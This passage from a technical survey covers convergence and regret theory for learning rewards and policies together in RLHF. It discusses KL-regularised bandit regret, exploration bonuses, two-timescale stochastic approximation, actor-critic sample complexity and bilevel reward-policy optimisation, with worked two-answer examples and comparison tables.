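*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* warns that an algorithm with logarithmic regularised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret. In the earlier example, where the regularised optimum loses 0.27 of true reward per answer, regularised regret stays at zero while ordinary regret grows in proportion to T, the fastest rate possible.

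Lowering the temperature reduces this loss, which adds at most τ · log(1/p) per round to the regularised regret, where p is the best answer's reference probability. With optimism, setting τ to about 1/√T keeps both the regularised regret and the total extra term near √T, the usual rate without a penalty. With greedy sampling, the factor exp(1/τ) reaches T when τ falls to 1/log T, which is about 0.07 for a million rounds, and the bound becomes vacuous. Since τ must stay above this level, the total extra term is at least of order T/log T, and the bound on average regret falls no faster than 1/log T. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* also converts Wu and colleagues' bound into one on unregularised regret.

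These bounds apply to the randomised policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead studies temperature-zero regret, the true reward a user would lose by taking the answer that r̂ ranks highest. Kang proves that, for greedy online RLHF, the cumulative regret stays below a constant however long training runs. With a fixed set of comparisons between reference answers, temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

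The proof requires a compact reward class that contains the true reward. It also requires that, under every reward function in the class, the best answer to each prompt scores higher than all others by at least a fixed margin. Under these conditions, a reward function that ranks the wrong answer first fits the comparisons measurably worse than the true one. The chance of selecting such a function after t rounds falls exponentially with t, and the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

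The margin is a strong assumption. A linear reward class that includes zero weights violates it, because zero weights make all answers tie. The class Kang fits in the simulations violates the assumption too, although the true reward there has a smallest gap of 0.27 (Kang searched for a problem with a gap of at least 0.2). Cumulative temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 rounds in those simulations, which used six answers and temperatures of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

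The constant in the theorem also grows exponentially as the temperature τ falls. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of exp(8B/τ), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, that factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem therefore explains why mistakes in the top-ranked answer can stop altogether, but doesn't guarantee that they stop within a realistic training run.

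| Result | What regret measures | Bound, up to constants | Exponential in 1/τ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | True reward of a random training policy | Below ε after C_cov · d · H³/ε² episodes | No penalty used |
| Zhao and colleagues | Regularised objective, cumulative | (d/τ) · log(NT) | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Regularised objective, cumulative | exp(1/τ) · d · log(NT) | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Regularised objective, cumulative | (1/τ) · exp(2/τ) · log T · log(NT) | Yes |
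| Kang | True reward of the top-ranked answer, cumulative | Does not grow with T | Yes, in the constant |

### Exploration bonuses that do not explore

Computing the uncertainty U for a language model is impractical, because it involves a search over all pairs of reward functions that fit the data. Several methods therefore add a cheaper bonus to the reward-fitting step. They look for a reward function that fits the comparisons and also gives a high value to the best policy for it:

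minimise over r: L(r) − κ · max over π of { E_π[ r ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and κ sets the strength of the bonus. Li and colleagues prove that fitting with the bonus leads to the same set of policies as fitting without it, even though the bonus looks like optimism.

The reason is that comparisons don't determine the constant c(s). Adding 1 to c(s) raises the bonus by κ without changing the likelihood or the policy, so the fitting step can increase the bonus without limit and still not make the policy more likely to choose any unfamiliar answer. In Li and colleagues' experiments with a KL penalty, a method with this bonus scored exactly the same as one without it.

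With some other penalties, the bonus is harmful. For the forward KL divergence, for example, it reduces to the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference policy's answers. This average is highest when π equals π_ref, so the bonus pulls the policy back towards answers that raters have already seen.

Fixing the constant repairs the KL version. If we require the average reward of some baseline answers to be zero, the closed form turns the bonus into

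−κτ · E_base[ log(π/π_ref) ]

Maximising this term lowers the probability of the baseline answers and raises the probability of others. It is the supervised term from the pessimistic version of DPO, where it trains the policy to imitate the baseline, with its sign reversed.

Practical methods already do something similar. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* adds a one-line bonus to online DPO that discourages answers typical of the reference policy. The method provably converges to a near-optimal policy under standard exploration conditions, without exponential dependence on 1/τ. Li and colleagues criticize the general formula, but they show that this bonus and two related ones, as implemented, fit their corrected framework.

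Their framework requires a bonus to encourage answers more strongly when earlier policies rarely gave them, and it uses the reference policy in place of those earlier policies. This property is weaker than optimism as Zhao and colleagues define it, because it doesn't ensure that the estimated reward is at least r*. The logarithmic regret bound therefore does not carry over.

In Li and colleagues' tests on general prompts, the corrected bonuses improved results only slightly. With a KL penalty and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain DPO beat the base model on 73.1% of prompts, compared with 74.3% to 75.0% for the three versions with bonuses. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, removing those it could already solve within two attempts. On the OlympiadBench competition problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 57.8% with DPO to between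 64.6% and 65.8% with the bonuses. Exploration should matter most on problems like these, where the policy's randomness seldom produces a correct answer.

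## Setting the relative speeds of the reward and policy updates

Most convergence proofs for training that updates the reward at every policy step rely on timescale separation, which means that either the reward or the policy changes much more slowly than the other. The faster one then settles at its equilibrium for the current value of the slower one, so the proof can analyze the slower one as if the faster one were always at that equilibrium.

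### Borkar's two-timescale theorem

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, gave this argument its standard form. Let x be the slow parameters and y the fast ones. Either can be the reward or the policy. The updates are

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + αₙ · ( F(xₙ, yₙ) + noise )

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + βₙ · ( G(xₙ, yₙ) + noise )

and the step sizes must satisfy

Σ αₙ = Σ βₙ = ∞, Σ (αₙ² + βₙ²) < ∞, αₙ/βₙ → 0

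The schedule αₙ = 1/n and βₙ = n^(−2/3) meets all three conditions. The ratio αₙ/βₙ falls to 0.1 after 1,000 steps and 0.01 after a million.

Suppose that for each fixed x, all solutions of dy/dt = G(x, y) converge to the same equilibrium λ(x), and that all solutions of the averaged equation dx/dt = F(x, λ(x)) converge to the same point x*. Then, under the remaining conditions below, (xₙ, yₙ) converges to (x*, λ(x*)) with probability one.

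The proof uses two time scales. If each step counts as βₙ units of time, x moves at a speed proportional to αₙ/βₙ, which goes to zero, so y approaches λ(x) as if x were fixed. If each step counts as αₙ units, y is already close to λ(x) and the noise averages out, so x follows the averaged equation.

Each assumption excludes something that occurs in practice:

- **Step sizes.** The infinite sums exclude schedules such as 1/n², which can stop the parameters before they arrive. The finite sum of squares excludes constant step sizes.
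- **Vanishing ratio.** This excludes any fixed ratio, such as ten policy steps for every reward step.
- **Lipschitz F, G and λ.** Their outputs may change at most in proportion to their inputs. This excludes a greedy policy, which jumps when two answers swap places in the ranking. With a KL penalty and two possible answers, the optimal probability of either answer changes by at most 1/(4τ) per unit of reward difference, which is 2.5 at τ = 0.1 and 25 at τ = 0.01.
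- **A single fast equilibrium.** If the policy is fast, this excludes rewards under which several policies are equally good. It also excludes unregularised softmax training, whose parameters grow without limit as the policy becomes greedy.
- **A single slow equilibrium.** If the reward is slow, this excludes objectives with several stationary points, like the cubic reward model above. It also excludes rewards that the data determine only up to a constant, unless the learner normalises them.
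- **Noise that averages zero given the past.** This excludes updates from successive states of one trajectory, because each state depends on the one before.
- **Bounded parameters.** This excludes a reward model fitted to comparisons that one answer always wins, since the likelihood keeps pushing the reward gap up.

Later theorems relax the last two conditions. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the parameters stay bounded and converge when the noise comes from a Markov chain. Their main step bounds the fast parameters by the largest value the slow ones have reached so far. But they assume a single chain with one stationary distribution, whereas a policy that collects its own data changes the chain as it learns.

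*Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) lets the slow parameters change the Markov chain that generates the data, and keeps them bounded by projecting them back into a fixed region. Its theorem covers a slow policy that generates the data. It does not apply when the reward is slow and the policy is fast, because the fast parameters then change the chain.

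### A linear example

A system with two variables shows why the speeds matter:

dx/dt = κ(x − 2y), dy/dt = x − y

Here κ is the speed of x relative to y. The second equation moves y towards x, much as a policy follows a reward parameter. If y were always at its equilibrium, y = x, the first equation would become dx/dt = −κx, and x would decay to zero for any speed κ. But y takes time to catch up with x, and while y is too small, x pushes itself further from zero.

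The eigenvalues μ of the joint system solve μ² + (1 − κ)μ + κ = 0. The system is stable when their real parts are negative, which requires κ to be below 1:

| κ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 and −0.77 | Decays to zero |
| 1 | i and −i | Cycles forever without growing or shrinking |
| 2 | 0.5 + 1.32i and 0.5 − 1.32i | Spirals outwards, growing about elevenfold per cycle |

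At κ = 0.1, the slower decay rate of 0.13 is close to the 0.1 that the averaged equation predicts. At κ = 2, that equation still predicts decay, but the system diverges.

Borkar's theorem guarantees convergence here for any schedule that meets its step-size conditions, because the ratio αₙ/βₙ eventually falls below 1. This can take many steps. With αₙ = 10/n and βₙ = n^(−2/3), the ratio stays above 1 until step 1,000, and x and y can grow more than a million-fold before they start to shrink.

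### From a limit to a finite-time bound

A finite-time proof replaces "y has settled" with a bound on the tracking error, e = y − λ(x). Suppose x should minimise an objective Φ, and F(x, λ(x)) is minus its gradient. Leaving out constants, the proof establishes two inequalities, in which every term is an average over runs:

- Tracking: new e² ≤ (1 − β) · e² + (α²/β) · ‖∇Φ‖² + β²
- Descent: new Φ ≤ Φ − α · ‖∇Φ‖² + α · e² + α²

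The tracking bound and the descent bound each contain an error term that depends on the other component. In the tracking bound, a large gradient moves x quickly, and the target λ(x) moves with it. In the descent bound, a large tracking error moves x in the wrong direction. The proof adds the two inequalities to bound a single potential function, Φ + w · e², where w > 0. If the step-size ratio α/β is small enough, the negative terms outweigh the coupling terms, and the potential decreases to a level set by the noise.

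In the linear example, e = y − x, and the potential x²/2 + e² works particularly well because the products of x and e cancel:

d/dt ( x²/2 + e² ) = −κx² − 2(1 − 2κ)e²

The right-hand side is negative whenever κ is below 1/2, which proves convergence for those values, but the system converges for all κ below 1. When κ is between 1/2 and 1, the tracking error can grow at first, so no weighted sum of x² and e² always decreases. A potential containing the product x · e would prove convergence for all κ below 1, but finding one is harder in realistic problems. A proved limit on the step-size ratio can therefore be stricter than necessary for convergence.

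When the updates are noisy, the mean squared tracking error settles at order β + (α/β)². The first term comes from noise in y's updates, and the second from y's lag behind a moving target. *Non-Expansive Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) proves that neither term is avoidable in the worst case. The lag term is at most of the same order as the noise term if α² is at most of order β³. The schedule α = 1/n and β = n^(−2/3) just meets this condition. Singh and colleagues prove that with this schedule the tracking error, without squaring, falls as n^(−1/3) with probability one, up to a logarithmic factor.

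*The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes* (2026) shows that with constant step sizes, the effect of the starting point fades geometrically but a steady error remains. For β = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the noise and lag terms are both 0.01. Reducing α to 0.0001 cuts the lag term to 0.0001 but leaves the noise term at 0.01.

### A critic as a third process

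Borkar and Konda (1997), in *The actor-critic algorithm as multi-time-scale stochastic approximation*, applied the two-timescale argument to actor–critic training with a known reward. The critic usually learns faster than the policy (the actor). Learning the reward adds a third process, and the critic's target then moves whenever the policy or the reward changes.

When the reward updates slowly, the natural order from fastest to slowest is critic, policy, reward. The critic's error biases the policy update, and the policy's error biases the reward update. The proof therefore needs a bound for each component and a potential function with three parts.

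*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a scheme with five timescales, because a penalty weight and the strength of the entropy regularisation also change during training. If the regularisation stays fixed, the algorithm needs about ε⁻³ samples to bring the squared gradient of its objective down to ε. If the regularisation fades to zero, so that the algorithm solves the original problem, the bound is ε⁻¹⁰. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this bound by 10 billion, compared with 1,000 when the regularisation is fixed. Both results show that the algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, but they don't guarantee low regret.

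### Which component should be slow

Changing the speeds affects which joint equilibria are stable, but their locations stay the same because F and G are both zero there at any speed. In the linear example, if x is the fast variable and y is held fixed, x has an equilibrium at 2y but moves away from it, so Borkar's condition fails.

Updating the reward more slowly than the policy suits problems where a reward is evaluated by the behaviour it produces, such as two-level problems and inverse reinforcement learning. The policy stays nearly optimal for the current reward, so the reward update can use the policy's behaviour to evaluate that reward. Updating the policy more slowly suits iterative RLHF, where the reward model should stay close to the best fit for the current policy's data. The policy then learns from a reward model that changes in response to the policy.

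Separating the timescales doesn't ensure that the slow component x moves in the right direction. Borkar's theorem takes the slow update F as given. If F leaves out how the fast component responds to x, the limit x* may not optimise x's objective, even if the fast component tracks x perfectly. This matters when the policy is the slow component, because the standard policy gradient leaves out the policy's effect on the reward model.

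When the reward is known, reversing the speeds of the actor and critic matters less, because both orders aim at the best policy for the same reward. Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) study training with a fast actor and a slow critic in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*. The usual order, with a fast critic and a slow actor, imitates policy iteration, which evaluates a policy and then improves it. The reversed order imitates value iteration, which keeps the policy nearly greedy for the current value estimates while those estimates improve.

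Panda and Bhatnagar also analyse a version with a cost limit, which is closer to the learned-reward setting. Its effective reward is r − m(h − c), where r is the reward, h is a cost, c is the limit and m is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. The actor updates faster than the critic, and m updates slowest, so the effective reward changes slowly. However, the agent observes r and h directly, and only m changes.

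### The cost of separation

Slowing one component can slow convergence. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, study slow steps of order 1/n and fast steps of order n^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1. Ideally, the slow component's mean squared error would fall as 1/n. Whether it does depends on how the tracking error e enters the slow update:

- If e enters linearly, positive and negative errors largely cancel over time, and the error falls as 1/n.
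- If it enters through a smooth curve, such as e², the leftover bias is small enough that the rate is still 1/n.
- If it enters through a kink, such as |e|, the errors cannot cancel. They leave a bias of order n^(−a/2), and the mean squared error falls only as n^(−a).

If a = 2/3 and we ignore constants, reaching a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶ takes about a billion steps in the kinked case and a million in the others. Sarkar and Aggarwal prove a matching lower bound for the unmodified algorithm. They also restore the 1/n rate by adding a third variable, updated at an intermediate speed, that estimates the bias so that the slow update can subtract it. This works in a simplified model where the learner observes the nonlinear term, but in most applications that term depends on the unknown equilibrium λ(x).

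The reward and policy updates don't always need separate timescales. Shen and Chen (2022) prove in *A Single-Timescale Analysis For Stochastic Approximation With Multiple Coupled Sequences* that all components can use steps of order 1/n if each update pulls strongly enough towards its equilibrium and the equilibria vary smoothly. The mean squared error then falls as 1/n for any number of components. The ratio of the steps doesn't have to vanish, but it must still be small enough. The linear example meets the conditions on the equations but diverges at κ = 2.

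The theorem also requires a chain in which each fast component's update depends only on itself and the component before it. A reward–policy–critic chain breaks this rule because the policy update uses the critic, which comes later.

### Single-timescale actor–critic with a known reward

In practice, actors and critics often learn at similar speeds. Several 2026 results cover this case, all with a known reward. Their rates are easy to misread because earlier papers reported needing order ε⁻² samples to bring the squared policy gradient below ε. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026), this corresponds to ε⁻⁴ samples for a policy within ε of the best one. The previous best bound for finding such a policy was ε⁻³.

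Kumar and colleagues achieve a rate of ε⁻², which no algorithm can improve on in the worst case. Their actor and critic both use steps of order k^(−1/2) at iteration k. The actor's inequality has the same form as the descent bound, with critic error as the tracking error. To reduce noise, the critic uses a form of momentum that corrects for outdated updates, and draws its samples from a buffer of recent experience. The potential function has a third part for the momentum error. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, enough exploration under every policy, and a buffer size proportional to the length of the run.

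Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving $\epsilon^{-2}$ Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, obtain the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for the last policy of the run. They require every state to be reachable from every other under at least one policy, but not necessarily under all policies. A fixed behaviour policy collects the data, so exploration does not depend on the policy being trained. The ratio of actor steps to critic steps can stay constant but must be below a problem-dependent threshold. The constants are very large. Even the better of the two sample bounds contains a factor of (1−γ)⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ at γ = 0.99.

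Panda and Bhatnagar cite as an advantage of separate timescales that earlier single-timescale actor–critic results don't guarantee stability with probability one. Singh and colleagues use separate timescales to prove an actor–critic bound in which the gap to the best policy in a restricted class shrinks as log(n)/n with probability one. The rate is this fast because the best policy lies on the boundary of the allowed region and the updates push towards it. A learned reward that changed the ranking of actions could move the optimum to another part of the boundary.

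Hamza and Chen's actor inequality gives a sense of how slowly a learned reward would have to change. With a perfect critic and a greedy target, an actor step of size ω multiplies the largest gap between the optimal and current Q-values by at most 1 − ω(1−γ). If the learned reward also changes by up to δ per step, both sets of Q-values can move by δ/(1−γ), which adds up to 2δ/(1−γ) to the gap. The two effects balance at a gap of

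2δ / ( ω(1−γ)² )

With γ = 0.99 and ω = 0.01, this bound is 2,000,000 · δ. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1, when the largest possible value is 100, requires the reward to change by no more than 0.0000005 per step. Typical changes may widen the gap much less, because the bound is for the worst case, in which every change in the reward widens the gap as much as possible.

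## Optimising reward and policy as one two-level problem

Timescale separation can make joint training settle, but whether the result is any good depends on the objective that the updates follow. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, wrote down such an objective for learning from preferences, with the reward above and the policy below:

minimise over x: Φ(x) = f(x, θ*(x)), where θ*(x) maximises J(x, θ)

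The upper level chooses the reward parameters x. The lower level responds with the policy parameters θ*(x) that maximise J, the policy's return under that reward, usually with an entropy or KL penalty. The upper loss f is the expected Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of answers that this policy generates. The reward parameters therefore affect the loss in two ways. They determine how well r̂ predicts the raters' choices and, through the policy, which pairs the raters see. (Other work reverses the order, with the policy above and the reward model responding to it.)

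### The total gradient

If the best policy changes smoothly with x, the chain rule gives the gradient of Φ:

∇Φ(x) = ∂f/∂x + (dθ*/dx)ᵀ · ∂f/∂θ

The first term holds the pairs fixed, so it is the gradient that ordinary refitting follows. The second, the response term, captures how a change in the reward changes the policy, which changes the pairs and therefore the loss.

As in Borkar's theorem, the best policy must be unique and must not jump as the reward changes. These conditions can fail without a regularisation penalty. Zeng and colleagues break ties between optimal policies by choosing the one with the highest entropy. They prove that this policy is unique and that the entropy-regularised optimum approaches it as the temperature τ falls to zero. Most other papers keep τ fixed and positive.

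### A minimum below the true reward

A problem with two answers shows what the response term does. Answers a and b have true rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each with probability 1/2, and τ is 1. The reward model has one parameter, the learned reward gap g between a and b, so the best policy gives a with probability p = σ(g/τ). The policy draws both answers of each pair independently.

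With probability 2p(1−p), the two answers differ. The expected loss on such a pair is

ℓ(g) = log(1 + e^g) − σ(1) · g

which is lowest at the true gap, g = 1. If the answers are identical, the model predicts an even choice and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for every g. The expected loss over all pairs is therefore

Φ(g) = log 2 − 2p(1−p) · ( log 2 − ℓ(g) )

| Learned gap g | Pairs that differ | Loss on those pairs | Expected loss Φ |
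|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 0.609 | 0.653 |
| 0.8 | 42.8% | 0.586 | 0.647 |
| 1 | 39.3% | 0.582 | 0.650 |
| 1.5 | 29.8% | 0.605 | 0.667 |

The minimum is at g ≈ 0.80. Lowering the gap from 1 to 0.8 makes the predictions slightly worse, but it also makes the policy more random, so fewer pairs consist of two identical answers with their high loss. The derivative shows the two effects separately:

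dΦ/dg = 2p(1−p) · [ σ(g) − σ(1) + (2p − 1)( log 2 − ℓ(g) )/τ ]

At g = 1, the refitting term σ(g) − σ(1) is zero, but the response term contributes 0.020, so gradient descent moves g below the true value. The two terms cancel at g ≈ 0.80.

With unlimited labels, a single refit without the response term reaches the true gap, g = 1. When an earlier policy drew the pairs, p in the factor 2p(1−p) is a constant, so the derivative is proportional to σ(g) − σ(1), which is zero only at g = 1. This holds whichever policy drew the pairs, so later refits stay at the true gap.

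The error is much larger at low temperatures:

| Temperature τ | Gap that minimises Φ | Probability of a at that gap | Probability of a at the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 69% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 81% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 82% | Almost 100% |

At temperature τ = 0.1, the policy loses 0.19 of true reward per answer, even though the reward model can represent the true reward and labels are unlimited. Lowering τ further barely helps, because the gap that minimises Φ shrinks almost in proportion to τ.

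Gaur and colleagues (2026) explain the effect by splitting the expected loss into two parts. The first is the KL divergence between the raters' choice probabilities and the model's, which is zero for the true reward. The second is the entropy of the raters' choices, or how unpredictable they are on the pairs they see. A better reward model can lower only the first part, but changing the policy can lower the second by producing pairs on which raters are more predictable. They also prove that the effect occurs in a problem with several steps and continuous states. With a true reward scale of 0.5 and τ = 2, the loss is lowest at a scale of about 0.494, and the resulting policy collects less true reward than the one trained on the correct scale.

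In the two-answer problem, discarding identical pairs and averaging over the rest moves the minimum back to g = 1. Keeping them but counting their loss as zero is worse than counting it as log 2, because Φ then falls towards zero as g grows without limit. With three or more answers, discarding identical pairs is not generally enough, because the policy can still favour pairs on which raters agree.

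Chakraborty and colleagues argue that standard RLHF uses an incorrect objective because it ignores how the policy affects the data. In this example, however, training recovers the true reward only if it ignores that effect. The response term is appropriate when the upper objective measures what the designer wants from the policy, such as how often a robot completes its task, and the reward is only a means of producing that behaviour. A comparison loss instead measures how well the reward model predicts choices.

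### Differentiating the optimality condition

The methods below differ mainly in how they compute dθ*/dx. The most direct approach uses the fact that ∂J/∂θ is zero at the best policy for every x. Differentiating this equation with respect to x gives

dθ*/dx = −[ ∂²J/∂θ² ]⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂θ∂x

In the two-answer problem, let θ be the policy's log-odds of giving a. At the optimum, the second derivative of J is −τp(1−p) and the mixed derivative is p(1−p), so dθ*/dg = 1/τ. This agrees with the closed form θ* = g/τ.

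Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, A-PARL, uses this formula. It takes K policy-gradient steps for the current reward, treats the result as the best policy, and takes one step along the estimated total gradient. The main obstacle to scaling is that the formula requires the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). For a policy with a million parameters, this matrix has a trillion entries.

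The paper proves that the average squared gradient of the upper objective falls as 1/T over T reward updates. The abstract calls this a sample complexity bound, but the theorem assumes all derivatives are known exactly, so it counts updates and not the data each one needs. The theorem also assumes the PL condition with a unique optimum.

In experiments on simulated robots, with a program in place of human raters, A-PARL needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods to solve a task. The theorem doesn't explain this gain, because it concerns the gradient of the comparison loss, while the experiments measured true reward.

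### Penalising a suboptimal policy

Penalty methods avoid the Hessian by comparing two policies. They replace the requirement that the policy be optimal with a charge for falling short:

Φ_c(x) = min over θ of { f(x, θ) + ( J(x, θ*(x)) − J(x, θ) )/c }

A small c makes the charge severe. If θ_c is the minimiser, the gradient is

∇Φ_c(x) = ∂f/∂x (x, θ_c) + [ ∂J/∂x (x, θ*) − ∂J/∂x (x, θ_c) ]/c

The derivative ∂J/∂x is the gradient of the reward, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits. The method therefore needs trajectories from two policies but no second derivatives. One policy is the best for the current reward, and the other has a slightly lower return but also a lower comparison loss.

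In the two-answer problem with g = 1 and c = 0.1, the first policy gives answer a 73.11% of the time and the second gives it 72.91% of the time. Here ∂J/∂g is the probability of a, so the estimated response term is (0.7311 − 0.7291)/0.1 = 0.0200. The exact value is 0.0202.

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) developed this approach for reinforcement learning. It proves that solving the penalised problem approximately solves the original one if the penalty weight λ = 1/c is large enough. Keeping the policy within δ of optimal takes a weight of order 1/δ if the penalty uses the shortfall in value, and 1/√δ if it uses a Bellman error. For δ = 0.01, these weights are 100 and 10, up to constants. The algorithm needs about λ/ε reward updates to reduce the squared gradient norm of the penalised objective to ε, but the paper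 doesn't bound the number of samples required.

Shen and colleagues also point out that in a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the upper loss becomes the DPO loss, evaluated on the policy's own answers instead of a fixed data set. Online DPO normally treats its sampled answers as fixed when it computes a gradient, so it leaves out the response term, and its fixed point in the two-answer problem is the true gap.

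Dividing by c amplifies noise. If we estimated each of the two probabilities above from 2,000 separate answers, the estimated response term would have a standard error of 0.14, seven times the term's true size. In *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025) accept this noise and reduce it by averaging over many samples. Their bound contains a term of order 1/(c²n), where n is the number of samples per update. Reaching a squared gradient of ε = 0.01 requires c to be about 0.1, so n must be about 10,000. With about 100 reward updates, the total is about a million samples, or ε⁻³, leaving out constants and logarithms.

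### Using the closed form of the best policy

With an entropy penalty, the best policy has a known form even in problems with many steps:

log π*(a | s) = ( Q*(s, a) − V*(s) )/τ

Here Q* and V* include the entropy bonus. Differentiating with respect to x shows how the reward changes the policy, with no Hessian to invert:

∇ log π*(a | s) = ( ∇Q*(s, a) − ∇V*(s) )/τ

The derivative ∇Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients from taking a in s and then following the best policy. An ordinary value-learning algorithm can therefore estimate it by using the reward gradient as the reward. In the two-answer problem, where only a's reward depends on g, ∇Q* is 1 for a and ∇V* is p, so the log-probability of a rises by (1 − p)/τ per unit of g.

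Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025) derived a total gradient of this kind for finitely many states and actions. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extended it to policies such as neural networks, which may be unable to represent the closed form exactly. They defined substitutes for ∇Q* and ∇V* that keep the same recursive structure, and proved that the error in the total gradient is proportional to the mismatch between the network's best policy and the closed form. For the error to be small, the two must be close both in their log-probabilities and in how those log-probabilities change with the reward.

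The method doesn't divide by a shrinking c, so it doesn't need extra samples to offset amplified noise. It reduces the squared gradient to ε, plus any error left by the mismatch, with about ε⁻² samples.

### Paired actors, critics and trajectories

Gaur and colleagues' 2026 method reaches the same rate but keeps the penalty approach. It stores the policy parameters U for the current reward and the scaled difference S between the two policies' parameters, so the second policy has parameters U + cS. Each iteration updates U, S, the critics and the reward together.

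The estimates for both policies use the same trajectories, weighted to correct for their different probabilities under each policy. In the two-answer example, we can draw 2,000 answers from the first policy and weight each by its probability under the second policy divided by its probability under the first. The weights are 0.997 for a and 1.007 for b, so the two estimates have nearly the same error, which mostly cancels when we subtract them. The standard error of the response term falls from 0.14 to about 0.0003. More generally, the noise in the difference shrinks in proportion to c, so dividing by c no longer amplifies it.

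The critics need similar treatment. Suppose each critic's value estimates are off by up to 0.1, and c is 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, dividing the difference between them by c can give an error of order 1. Gaur and colleagues train the second critic as the first plus c times a learned correction, so the two critics' errors differ only by order 0.01, and dividing by c leaves an error of order 0.1. Enlarging a scale parameter in the critic makes this error as small as required.

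As a result, the number of samples per iteration has to grow only logarithmically as c shrinks. The proof combines the errors of all the components in a single potential function, as in the tracking argument for separate timescales, but here the step sizes keep fixed ratios to one another. They are all of order ε, and training takes about ε⁻² iterations. The guarantee covers the reward from a randomly chosen iteration.

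The theorem has demanding conditions. The critic's features must represent the regularised value of every policy near the starting point, for every reward. The penalty must also be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the return, so that there is one best policy in a small region around the reference policy. In the paper's worked example with continuous states, the sufficient condition requires the penalty weight τ to be at least 32/(1−γ) times a bound on that curvature, or 3,200 times at γ = 0.99. The policy can then move only slightly from the reference policy. The algorithm checks that the policy parameters stay inside this region. If a check fails, which happens with probability at most ε, the algorithm returns the initial reward.

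In that worked example, the squared gradient measured over ten random seeds fell roughly as the theorem predicts. On a simulated walking task, which the theorem does not cover, the method achieved higher average returns than an adapted version of the 2025 algorithm.

### Comparing the rates

The table gives the number of samples needed to bring the expected squared gradient of the upper objective down to ε, leaving out constants and logarithms:

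| Result | Samples | States and actions | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Gao and Yuan | ε^(−3.5) | Finite | Fixed entropy penalty |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | ε⁻³ | Continuous | PL condition for every reward; critic error adds a floor |
| Zeng and colleagues | ε⁻³ | Finite | Fixed entropy penalty; PL condition; invertible Hessian |
| Saxena and colleagues | ε⁻² | Continuous | Policy class nearly contains the closed form; any mismatch adds a floor |
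| Gaur and colleagues (2026) | ε⁻² | Continuous states, finite actions | Strong KL penalty; local policy region; exact critic features |

At ε = 0.01, the counts run from 10 million for the first row to 10,000 for the last two. The rows have different objectives, however, since the last result concerns the best policy near the reference policy, while the finite-state results concern the best of all policies. Zeng and colleagues bound the smallest expected gradient so far. Their theorem doesn't identify the iteration that achieved it, but it holds however long training runs, whereas methods that solve the policy problem again for each reward have to fix their target accuracy in advance.

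An exponent of −2 may be close to the best achievable. Gaur and colleagues (2026) cite a lower bound of the same order for first-order methods on general two-level problems with a strongly convex lower level. That bound doesn't settle the question for reinforcement learning, where the problems have more structure and the algorithms receive different information.

Published comparisons of these papers need checking against the versions of the papers they used. The October 2025 version of Gaur and colleagues' paper presents its bound as the first sample complexity result for two-level reinforcement learning and lists earlier work as having none. Three papers from 2026 credit Yang, Gao and Yuan with a bound of ε^(−3.5). In their 2026 comparison, Gaur and colleagues cite the sixth version of Zeng and colleagues' preprint. Saxena and colleagues describe Gaur and colleagues' 2025 result as assuming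 a PL condition on the upper objective, but that paper applies the condition to the penalised policy problem.

### Smooth policies that violate the PL condition

For a policy with parameters θ, the PL condition requires a constant μ > 0 such that

½ · ‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ μ · ( J* − J(θ) )

for every θ under consideration, where J* is the best achievable value. A single suboptimal policy with a zero gradient violates it. The 2026 paper by Gaur and colleagues shows that such policies exist even when everything else is well behaved. Take one state and two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and let the policy choose the better action with probability

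p(θ) = ½ + ¼ sin θ

This policy is smooth, p always lies between ¼ and ¾, and a table with two entries can represent the action values exactly. At θ = −π/2, the gradient is zero but p is only ¼.

Gradient ascent would normally leave that point, because it is the worst policy in the class. The paper's second example is a real trap:

p(θ) = ½ + ( cos θ + ½ cos 2θ )/6

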